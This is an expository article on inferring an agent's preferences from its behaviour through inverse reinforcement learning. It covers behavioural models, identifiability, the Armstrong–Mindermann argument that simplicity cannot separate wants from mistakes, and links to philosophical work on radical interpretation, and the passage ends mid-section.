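# Inferring another agent's preferences: the assumptions required and how they affect accuracy

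## The inference problem and the assumptions it requires

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its sequence of decisions. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but economists had worked on their own version, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two fields separately arrived at much the same mathematics.

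Economists infer preferences to predict how people would respond to a tax that nobody has tried. Biologists use IRL to study animal behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a goal. For example, nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, but a machine might learn the goal by watching people scramble eggs.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is hard because what an agent does depends on what it believes, how far ahead it thinks and how often it makes mistakes, as well as on what it wants. Someone who turns down a job may dislike the work, or may have misread the salary. An observer who sees only the refusal has to make assumptions about these other factors before concluding anything about what the person wants.

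### Rewards, policies and behavioural models

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and probabilities of moving from one situation to another. For example, an agent might be able to take a prize at once or walk down a corridor to a different prize three steps away. The situations are the places where the agent can stand, and the actions are taking and walking. The *transition function*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. In this example, it includes the chance that the far prize is still there when the agent arrives. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present situation and action, not on earlier history.

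The *reward function* R describes numerically what the agent wants, by giving a value R(s, a) to each action a in each situation s. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let the reward depend on the next situation s′. Within one environment this adds nothing, because one can average the reward over the possible next situations. But that average depends on T, so it is no longer correct when the environment changes.

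The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward three steps away counts for γ³ of its face value, which is 0.729 if γ is 0.9 and one eighth if γ is 0.5. (Economists write this factor as β. In the formulas below β has its machine-learning meaning, the reliability with which an agent picks the better action.)

From these pieces follows the long-run value of an action:

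Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, b)

The sum is over the possible next situations, and the maximum is over the actions b available in each. So Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the agent chooses the best actions from then on.

An agent's *policy*, π(a | s), describes its behaviour completely by giving the probability of each action in each situation. An observer with unlimited data would know the policy exactly but still could not observe R directly.

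The *behavioural model*, which some papers call the "planner", is the assumed rule that turns an agent's reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate define it as a function f from the set of all reward functions to the set of all policies. An agent with reward function R follows the policy π = f(R). The observer sees π and tries to invert f, looking for reward functions that f would turn into π.

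This inference can fail in two ways. First, the function f may map many different reward functions to the same policy, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them. A reward function is *identified* if, given the assumptions, it is the only one that fits unlimited data. Second, the agent may actually follow a different rule g, which is called *misspecification*. The observer then unknowingly solves f(R′) = g(R), and R′ may be nothing like R. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification to remain in every application except perhaps very narrow ones, because a complete account of how human wants produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

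### Inference from a finite record

Real observers have a list of actions rather than a whole policy, so they work with probabilities. The most common method in economics is maximum likelihood. The observer guesses a reward function, solves the agent's decision problem under that guess, and calculates how probable each recorded action would have been. The observer multiplies those probabilities to score the guess, then adjusts the guess to raise the score, and repeats. Every new guess requires solving the decision problem again, which is why so much of the work that Rawat and Rust survey is about solving it with less computation.

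The alternative is Bayes' rule:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the prior, which represents the observer's beliefs about the reward function before seeing anything, and the result is a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir argued for this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) because a typical record of behavior contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a spot from which its usual move leads back to the same spot 40% of the time and to each of two other places 30% of the time. The agent may like the spot, or it may just as well like either of the other places and use the spot to get there.

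Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, is not exploring, and keeps the same policy throughout. The fixed policy allows the observer to multiply the probabilities of separate actions together.

### The three standard models

Both methods need the probability of an action given a reward function. Most IRL work gets it from one of three behavioural models.

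Under the *optimal* model, which Ng and Russell used, the agent only ever takes actions of the highest long-run value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max Q(s, b)

The model is simple but brittle. It assigns probability zero to any mistake under the agent's true reward function, so a single mistake makes the observer reject that reward function.

The *Boltzmann-rational* or noisily rational model softens this. The agent can take any action, and takes better ones more often:

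π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. With two actions whose values differ by 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the model becomes the optimal one, in which the chosen option is worth at least as much as every alternative. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula from an agent that settles for good enough. They assume that its choices fall short of the best available by some fixed amount on average, then pick the most random distribution that fits this assumption. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

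The *maximum causal entropy* model grew out of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Here randomness is part of what the agent maximises. At each step it collects its reward plus a bonus of H/β, where H is the entropy of its choice, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 for a certain choice and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin flip. The resulting policy has the same exponential shape:

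π(a | s) = exp(β Qₑ(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Qₑ(s, b))

Only the values differ. In Qₑ a softened maximum replaces the hard one:

Qₑ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Qₑ(s′, b))

The inner sum again runs over the actions b available in s′.

A small example shows the difference between Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. One door leads to a room with a single prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with two such prizes, of which the agent may take only one. Without discounting, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks each door half the time, since the best prize behind each is the same. Under maximum causal entropy, the second room is worth more because it offers a choice, and the agent picks that door two times in three. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these two models would either infer a preference for the second door that the agent does not have, or miss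 one that it does have.

Economists derived the second formula differently. They assume that the agent always makes the best choice, but that each action carries a small private bonus or penalty the observer cannot see. If these hidden amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like those of an entropy-maximising agent. Ramachandran and Amir treat a choice that looks suboptimal as an error, whereas the economists treat it as a sensible response to the hidden bonus or penalty.

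When there are just two options and nothing to decide afterwards, the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models coincide. They reduce to the *Bradley-Terry* formula for comparisons:

P(x over y) = exp(β r(x)) / (exp(β r(x)) + exp(β r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(x) − r(y))))

where r(x) is the total reward of option x. Developers of language models rely on this formula when they train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice, which is to treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes letting it vary with the context.

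The choice of β determines how much a single observation changes an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks someone is equally likely to value an apple 1 unit more than a pear or a pear 1 unit more than an apple, and then sees that person take the apple. With β = 1, the probability that the person values the apple more rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 5, the same observation raises it to 99.3%.

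### Four classes of assumption

An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula to model noise in an agent's choices makes four separate assumptions about the agent: how rational it is, how much it can compute, what form its goal takes, and what it believes.

Procrastination is a good test of the first assumption, that the agent is rational. In an essay on IRL and human values, Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Finishing earlier is slightly better, so a rational agent does the task on the first day or never. Alice does it on the ninth. An observer who assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise is very confident after six days that the task is worth less to her than the effort it takes. When Alice finally does the work, this observer's estimate jumps back to about where it started, because the observer can explain the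 whole sequence only as noise. A second observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give so much weight to immediate effort and pleasure that they keep postponing what they meant to do. This observer never becomes confident that Alice does not care about the task.

The formula also implicitly assumes that the agent can compute Q, since its choice probabilities depend on Q. Computing Q means working out the consequences of every action to the end. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to estimate its action values perfectly, which is a strange requirement for a model meant to capture the agent's limits. Other models represent those limits in the planning process. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the agent as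 a planner that alternates between brief searches and actions. An observer using such a model can recognise the agent's goal even when the agent got stuck before reaching it.

Writing down a reward function assumes that the agent's wants can be represented as numbers that add up over time, and most applications assume more. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers the preferences of language models from their play in three games about cooperation and shared resources. Its reward function includes four concerns: the player's own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality, and the environment. That list is sensible for such games, but it has no term for keeping promises. If a player cooperated because it had promised to, its promise-keeping would appear in the estimates as something else, probably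 concern for others.

Beliefs are the easiest class to overlook because the formula includes them in the transition function. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes that this person knew the opening hours, the trip seems to show that the person likes walks. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. An observer can instead assume the goal and infer the beliefs, as in a study they cite of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that the players wanted to win the game and inferred from the direction of each serve what they believed about their chances. The observer cannot infer both the goal and the beliefs from the serves alone.

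A question closely related to the agent's beliefs is what else it could have done. Jeon and colleagues point out that the set of options is often implicit. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it on, and the act is informative only when compared with that alternative. If the observer wrongly assumes the agent had an option, the inference will err in a predictable direction, because the agent will seem to dislike that option.

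An observer can infer some of this from the agent's behavior instead of assuming it in advance. Abels and colleagues estimate preferences together with a discount factor, the probability that the player looks only one step ahead, the precision of the player's choices, a tendency to repeat actions, and a rate of random lapses. Each of these could explain an action that would otherwise count as evidence about preferences. Including them therefore allows more explanations of the same record, and a given record may not be enough to distinguish them.

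### Three meanings of accuracy

"The inferred preferences are accurate" can mean at least three things, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the others.

In the weakest sense, an observer has inferred an agent's preferences if it can predict what the agent will do next in the same environment. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the trips they had set aside for testing. Such predictions are useful for navigation but are weak evidence about what an agent wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that this person enjoys boring work will be right on 99 of the 100 days, and may well score higher than one who understands that there is a goal but makes small mistakes about how the work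 leads to it.

A stronger requirement, and the main purpose of the economists' models, is to predict behaviour after the environment changes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so no one could look up how buyers behave under a low one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other taxes. A good fit to past behaviour is not enough for such predictions, because some changes to a reward function, known as potential shaping, leave behaviour the same in the environment where the observer collected the data but alter it elsewhere.

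Another requirement is that someone can act on the inferred preferences for the agent's benefit. The natural measure of this is *regret*, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Ramachandran and Amir separately measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the loss from following a policy suited to the inferred rewards. A large error in the inferred rewards may cause no loss if it never changes a decision.

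Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains why better prediction does not lead to this third kind of accuracy. A perfect predictor of a person can imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better on the person's behalf, a helper has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the record of behaviour does not label them. A helper should correct an occasional odd choice if it is an error, but correcting it does harm if the person was responding to some private circumstance. Data that fit the common formula equally well under both readings of noise cannot show which is right.

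Abels and colleagues check something close to each of the three. They predict play in held-back game settings and in the other games, and they compare the inferred preferences with those they had instructed the language models to have, across 24 profiles. Estimating preferences and decision-making together predicted held-back play better than assuming optimal planning did, and models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. The inferred preferences matched the instructions less closely. They reflected the broad priorities, but the exact weights varied with the game and the language model. This comparison is the hardest to interpret because a language model instructed to care about the environment may not actually do so.

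### One choice with many explanations

The two-prize corridor is small enough to work through completely. The agent can take a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth L three steps later, and it takes the early prize 80% of the time. The task is to infer from this how much the agent values the late prize.

Assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and that, having set off, it has nothing further to decide. Let q be the chance, in the agent's own belief, that the late prize will arrive. The early option is then worth 1 and the late one γ³qL. By the Bradley-Terry formula the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, equals β times the difference between the two:

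ln 4 = β (1 − γ³qL), and therefore L = (1 − ln 4/β) / (γ³q)

Only the 80% on the right-hand side comes from the observed behaviour, and everything else there is an assumption. The table gives the value of L under five sets of assumptions, along with the share of early choices each set would imply if the late prize were only one step away.

| Assumptions | Inferred L | Early choices with the late prize one step away |
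|---|---|---|
| β = 5, γ = 0.9, q = 1 | 0.99 | 63% |
| β = 5, γ = 0.5, q = 1 | 5.78 | under 0.01% |
| β = 5, γ = 0.9, q = 0.5 | 1.98 | 63% |
| β = 1, γ = 0.9, q = 1 | −0.53 | 81% |
| β = 1.39, agent cannot see three steps ahead | anything | depends on L |

All five fit the original behaviour perfectly. In the first row the agent likes the two prizes almost equally, while in the second it is impatient and values the late prize nearly six times as much. A wrong discount factor distorts the inference so much because the factor applies once for every step. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies L by about 5.8 over three steps, and would multiply it by 357 over ten.

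The negative value in the fourth row follows from assuming that β = 1. An agent with that β is so unreliable that it would pick a worthless late prize 27% of the time. This agent picks the late prize only 20% of the time, so the observer has to conclude that the prize is worse than nothing.

In the last row, the agent ignores the late prize when deciding. It compares 1 with 0, and a β of 1.39 alone accounts for the 80%, so the prize could have any value, positive or negative.

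Errors of this sort can partly offset one another. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations in which short-sighted choosers compared pairs of options while the observer's formula omitted discounting. Fitting β to the choices, instead of fixing it beforehand, improved the inferred rewards substantially, but only over a limited range of discount factors. A fitted β can compensate for some of the misfit, but β and γ affect L differently, as the second and fourth rows show, so one cannot replace the other in general.

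Suppose a helper can give the agent either prize immediately and with certainty. In the first row, the choice hardly matters. In the second and third, the helper should give the late prize, and in the fourth, the early one. If the second row is true but the helper believes the fourth, the regret is 4.78, several times the value of the prize the agent receives.

More observations of the same choice would only confirm the 80%. Changing the choice helps, but each change tests only some of the assumptions. Moving the late prize closer distinguishes the impatient agent in the second row from the other two, but leaves the first and third rows tied at 63%. Those two could be separated by leaving the prize where it was and convincing the agent that it is certain to arrive. An agent that never doubted this will still take the early prize 80% of the time, while one that did will take it about 10% of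 the time.

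## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The corridor example covered only five sets of assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how those preferences produce its actions. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. It must then split the policy π into a behavioural model f and a reward function R such that f(R) = π. Any pair (f, R) that satisfies this equation is *compatible* with the behaviour.

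### Every reward function fits every policy

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some behavioural model f satisfies f(R) = π. To prove this, let f be the rule that produces π no matter what reward function the agent has. Then f(R) = π.

Watching the agent in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity, because its behaviour across a thousand environments is one larger policy, and the same proof applies to it. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling all the rewards does not change which behaviour is optimal, and some other ambiguities can be resolved by observing a perfectly rational agent in enough environments.

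Bayes' rule meets the same obstacle. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, f) × P(f)

where the sum runs over behavioural models. An observer with no prior P(f) over those models cannot calculate it, so the inference never starts. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

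"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes three explanations of an agent's policy π that it calls degenerate. In the first, the agent follows π whatever its rewards are. The other two use a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, follows π if its reward function is R_π. An anti-greedy agent, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, follows π if its reward function is −R_π. More generally, changing the sign of the reward function in any explanation leaves the predicted behaviour the same if the behavioural model changes the sign back.

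The table applies these explanations to a chess player who plays well but sometimes blunders.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Looks for good moves and misses some | Point out her blunders |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes these moves regardless | Anything, since she does not care |
| Greedy | To make exactly these moves | Always picks the move she wants most | Leave her alone, blunders included |
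| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly these moves | Always picks the move she wants least | Stop her from making the moves she picks |
| Reversed | To lose | Pursues the opposite of what she wants, with occasional lapses | Help her lose |

All five predict the same moves in every position. A record of her games, however long, supports them equally.

### What an assistant stands to lose

Suppose an assistant now has to act for the agent. In symbols, its regret is

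Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is what the assistant's policy π earns in the long run under the true reward function R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a related problem, in which an agent sees a corrupted version of its reward:

max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R

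The right-hand side is half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function. So whatever policy the assistant chooses, its loss under some reward function is at least half of that maximum. The assistant cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the agent's behaviour.

The proof of the bound starts with the policy and reward function that produce the largest loss, M. Under that reward function, the assistant's policy earns something between the worst and the best possible. If its earnings are in the lower half of that range, the assistant loses at least M/2. If they are in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy better than the assistant's by at least M/2, so the assistant again loses at least that much.

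Suppose an assistant must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the agent. Picking one outright could lose as much as 2 compared with the better choice, while flipping a coin has an expected loss of at most 1, whatever the agent wants. Studying the agent's behaviour cannot improve that guarantee without further assumptions.

This is a bound on the worst case. An assistant would expect to lose much less if it had good reason to think that people rarely want the opposite of what they seem to want, but that reason has to come from something other than their behaviour.

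### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not get around the first theorem. In machine learning, a preference of this kind usually does get around such results. It also seems to explain why most people would reject the degenerate explanations as contrived.

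They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply f to R", to output π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Conversely, a program that outputs π needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent agent the addition is "do this whatever the rewards are". For the greedy agent it is "reward this, then choose the highest reward", which takes little more than a loop. Putting the two steps together gives

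K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + a little more

Reversal is even simpler, since it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the behavioural model. It leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged for any pair, including the one that people would consider correct.

The size of "a little" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes pages to write. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most c to the length of the program. They prove that in such a language the programs for the degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair, and that the programs for a pair and its reversal differ in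 length by at most c. The proofs are short, largely because the results follow closely from the definition. Ordinary languages plausibly have a small c, since loops and minus signs are short in all of them. But this is a judgement, and Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language as one whose c "we feel is intuitively low enough".

Even a small difference in length can matter. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the correct pair were ten bits shorter than its reversal, it would be 1,024 times as probable. But switching to another reasonable language could change the lengths by ten bits and alter which pair is favoured, and no observation would correct the mistake. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later essay on this argument, contrasts this with physics, where either of two theories that make identical predictions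 will do in practice. But an assistant deciding whether to help the chess player win or lose needs to know which pair is correct.

The theorems therefore do not rule out that the correct pair might be the simplest of all, by a small margin. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not. They call a pair correct, or "reasonable", if it fits human judgements about rationality, and they argue that such a pair must contain a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this bias in each case. The degenerate pairs contain no comparable detail, since by their own standards the indifferent and greedy agents never lose anything through their choices and the anti-greedy agent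 loses 1 at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the information needed to separate an agent's wants from its mistakes is not in its behaviour. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answers are rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The split between wants and mistakes therefore depends partly on who makes it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the split, without success.

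### Replies to the argument

Reviewers had doubts about this last step before publication. In the reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) published by NIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that the draft simply assumed that biases remain complex even for someone who knows the policy, and added that its results would mean little if its constant were large. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the score, but the explanation was not a proof. A second reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about people without an experiment on people. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the theorem that every reward function fits every policy needs no experiment.

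Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised a more damaging objection. The arguments for the conjecture show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The conjecture holds only if the reasonable pair is more complex than the shortest program that generates the behaviour, and the reasonable pair may be that program. If people act as they do because they have wants and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest way to reproduce their actions may be to represent those wants and imperfections. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the reasonable pair to generate π, so it would be slightly longer.

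Kokotajlo also objected that the same argument would make simplicity useless for finding the laws of physics, a conclusion few people accept. A "law" that lists every event in the history of the universe would explain that history, and its description would be only slightly longer than the history's own. Armstrong replied that a physicist who could predict everything would have finished the job, whereas an observer who can predict a person perfectly still has to separate wants from mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and need laws for that.

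Armstrong compared the two kinds of explanation to compressed files. One file unpacks into the behaviour, and the other into the behaviour plus a detailed account of the person's biases, so the second should be larger. This follows only if the account of biases is hard to derive from the shortest program for the behaviour, and Kokotajlo questioned whether it is. Armstrong granted that an easy derivation might exist but took the failure to find one as evidence against it. The conjecture remains open, and measurement cannot settle it, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for an object.

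Kokotajlo also suspected that simplicity is insufficient, but for a different reason. The shortest program for a person's behaviour probably has many parts that don't divide cleanly into preferences and planning. People would still have to decide which parts a helper should serve and which it should improve on.

Asking a person does not by itself settle which explanation of their behaviour is correct, because speaking is also behaviour. Someone who says "I would be exercising now if I were more sensible" may be identifying a mistake, but an indifferent agent would produce the same sentence, and a greedy agent might simply want to say it. To treat the sentence as evidence about what the speaker wants, the observer must first assume that the speaker is sincere and has some insight into their own mistakes.

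### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. These concern the reward function or the behavioural model, and no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently make some already, since they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, even though the first theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that preferences are an interpretation people instinctively place on one another, rather than a fact about an agent. On this view, the interpretation feels like a fact because people share it.

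Noisy rationality is a normative assumption. An observer who fixes β above 0 rules out the indifferent agent, whose rewards do not affect its choices, and agents that systematically choose worse actions. The observer still cannot rule out a version of the greedy explanation, in which the agent is perfectly rational and its reward is for doing exactly what it does. Researchers who try to learn the behavioural model from data also make a normative assumption if they assume the model is close to noisy rationality.

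Other normative assumptions are more specific. An observer may assume that paying more for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant number is a bias, but that paying more because the chocolate tastes better is a preference. The observer may also assume that choices people regret were usually mistakes. A helper who assumes this would correct the chess player's blunders if she regrets them, but would also misjudge a good decision as a mistake if someone regrets it because it happened to turn out badly.

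A few such assumptions may not be enough. Armstrong estimates that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other pairs almost as bad would take their place. An observer who excluded all of those too would in effect have written out the reasonable pair by hand. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests referring an AI system that already understands human concepts to an existing collection of material, which would take less work than spelling everything out. The system would then adopt whatever view of human error that material contains.

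### Charity and radical interpretation

Decades earlier, philosophers had studied a similar problem called *radical interpretation*, which is working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of these in advance. *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004) describes a choice as the result of two unknowns: how much the person values each possible outcome and how likely they think each one is. The researchers who studied tennis serves could assume what the players valued and infer what they believed, but a radical interpreter has to start without knowing either.

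In the 1920s, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to use a person's choices to infer both how much they value outcomes and how probable they think events are. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between getting tea if it rains and coffee if it stays dry, and getting the reverse. If the rain itself does not matter to them, they must think it as likely as not. The observer can then use rain as a fair coin. If the person is also indifferent between getting juice for certain and getting tea if it rains and coffee if it stays dry, they must value juice exactly halfway between tea and coffee. After measuring enough values this way, the observer can use other choices to infer how probable the person thinks other events are.

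Each inference in that procedure holds only if the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities. As Davidson explains, Ramsey could separate the two unknowns only by requiring the person's choices to form a rational pattern. The method also assumes that the person understands the gambles as the experimenter does, which makes meaning a third unknown. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" differently. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible.

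That inference relies on the *principle of charity*, which for Davidson means interpreting people as being right about most things by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thinks we cannot understand anyone without charity, and that it therefore could not lead to massive error. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if this were true, traditional doubts about whether the external world exists could not even arise, which is absurd. McGinn's own method begins with what a person perceives and assigns beliefs and meanings afterwards. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, agrees with Davidson that charity is not optional.

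Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the position of every particle in his body and how he would act in circumstances that never arise. This interpreter knows even more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, but still needs six constraining principles to work out what Karl believes, wants and means.

| Principle | What the interpretation must do | What this assumes about Karl |
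|---|---|---|
| Charity | Give him the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place | His basic values and way of learning from evidence are roughly ours |
| Rationalization | Make each action the best available, given his beliefs and desires | He is rational |
| Truthfulness | Give him the beliefs and desires of someone who takes part in truthful conversation | He generally tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same |
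| Generativity | Derive the meanings of his sentences from a finite and fairly simple set of rules | His language is systematic |
| Manifestation | Match his beliefs to what he is disposed to say | He is not usually hiding what he thinks |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours | Translation does not change what he thinks |

Lewis's preferred method first assigns Karl's beliefs and desires, using only Charity and Rationalization, and treats his speech as one more kind of behaviour. This first stage is close to the IRL problem, and the two principles exclude different explanations of the chess player. Rationalization excludes the anti-greedy player, who always does what she least wants. It allows the greedy player, for whom every move really is the best available, but Charity excludes her because hardly anyone in her place would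 have a basic desire to make exactly those moves, blunders included. But Rationalization, read strictly, also excludes the ordinary explanation, that she wants to win and sometimes chooses badly. Lewis expects the principles to hold only "for the most part, more or less", so an interpreter has to balance them.

Unlike the essay that treats preferences as a stance, Lewis holds that physical facts determine what Karl wants, to the extent that anything does. His six principles come from common sense and partly define what "belief" and "desire" mean. He allows some indeterminacy when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl's mind satisfied all the principles perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a principle was missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem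 is consistent with this because it allows any behavioural model, while Lewis's principles restrict the model.

Decision theory was supposed to provide the most exact of those restrictions. Lewis and Davidson both drew on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version, in which the observer needs only the agent's preferences about which statements are true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* shows that this theory does not determine an agent's beliefs, even if the agent satisfies it perfectly. The preferences fix only the product of each statement's probability and its value. In the following example, an agent faces three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen.

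| Outcome | First interpretation: probability, value | Second interpretation: probability, value | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 30%, 1 | 45%, 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Large gain | 25%, 2 | 50%, 1 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 45%, −1.78 | 5%, −16 | −0.80 |

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of "a small gain or a loss" is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes' values. Both interpretations therefore rank all the outcomes and their combinations in the same order. On the first, the agent thinks a small gain is more likely than a large one and expects a moderate loss almost half the time. On the second, the agent thinks a large gain is more likely and fears an unlikely disaster. A helper offering insurance would need to know which interpretation is correct.

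Davidson considered the looser results of Jeffrey's theory appropriate, and compared the indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison doesn't fit this case, because the two interpretations disagree about which gain is more likely, whereas changing units never changes which of two objects is heavier. The interpreter could restore a unique ranking of beliefs by assuming that the agent's desires have no upper limit, so that for anything the agent wants there is something it wants more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like that. Among the other theories they examine, some obtain a unique answer by requiring more consistency than any real person has, and others by requiring the interpreter to know things about the agent's mind that could not be learned from physical facts alone.

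## What stays undetermined when the agent is assumed noisily rational

The single normative assumption that the agent is noisily rational, with β above 0, rules out the chess player who wants to lose and the one who wants nothing. Infinitely many reward functions still fit the agent's behavior, because each choice depends on both the action's immediate reward and the rewards the agent expects later as a result. Most of the exact results on this ambiguity concern maximum causal entropy agents, whose choices look the same as those of the agents in economists' models.

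### Ten numbers and 201 unknowns

Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same situation and taking the logarithm gives

ln(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

So choice probabilities determine only the differences in long-run value between options in the same situation. With β = 1, someone who picks the beach over the museum 73% of the time values the beach 1 unit more, but may enjoy both or dislike both. The probabilities also don't directly show how the value of one situation compares with that of another.

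If an agent has 10 situations and 2 actions in each, its policy contains 10 free numbers, because the probability of one action fixes the probability of the other. The agent has 20 rewards, one for each combination of situation and action, and a belief about where each combination leads. Each belief takes 9 numbers, since the probabilities of the 10 next situations must add up to 1, so the beliefs take 180 numbers in total. With the rewards and the discount factor, there are 201 unknowns.

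The count leaves out β because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the policy unchanged. The observer can therefore set β to 1, which fixes the unit of reward. In the corridor example, β mattered because the early prize's value was already fixed at 1.

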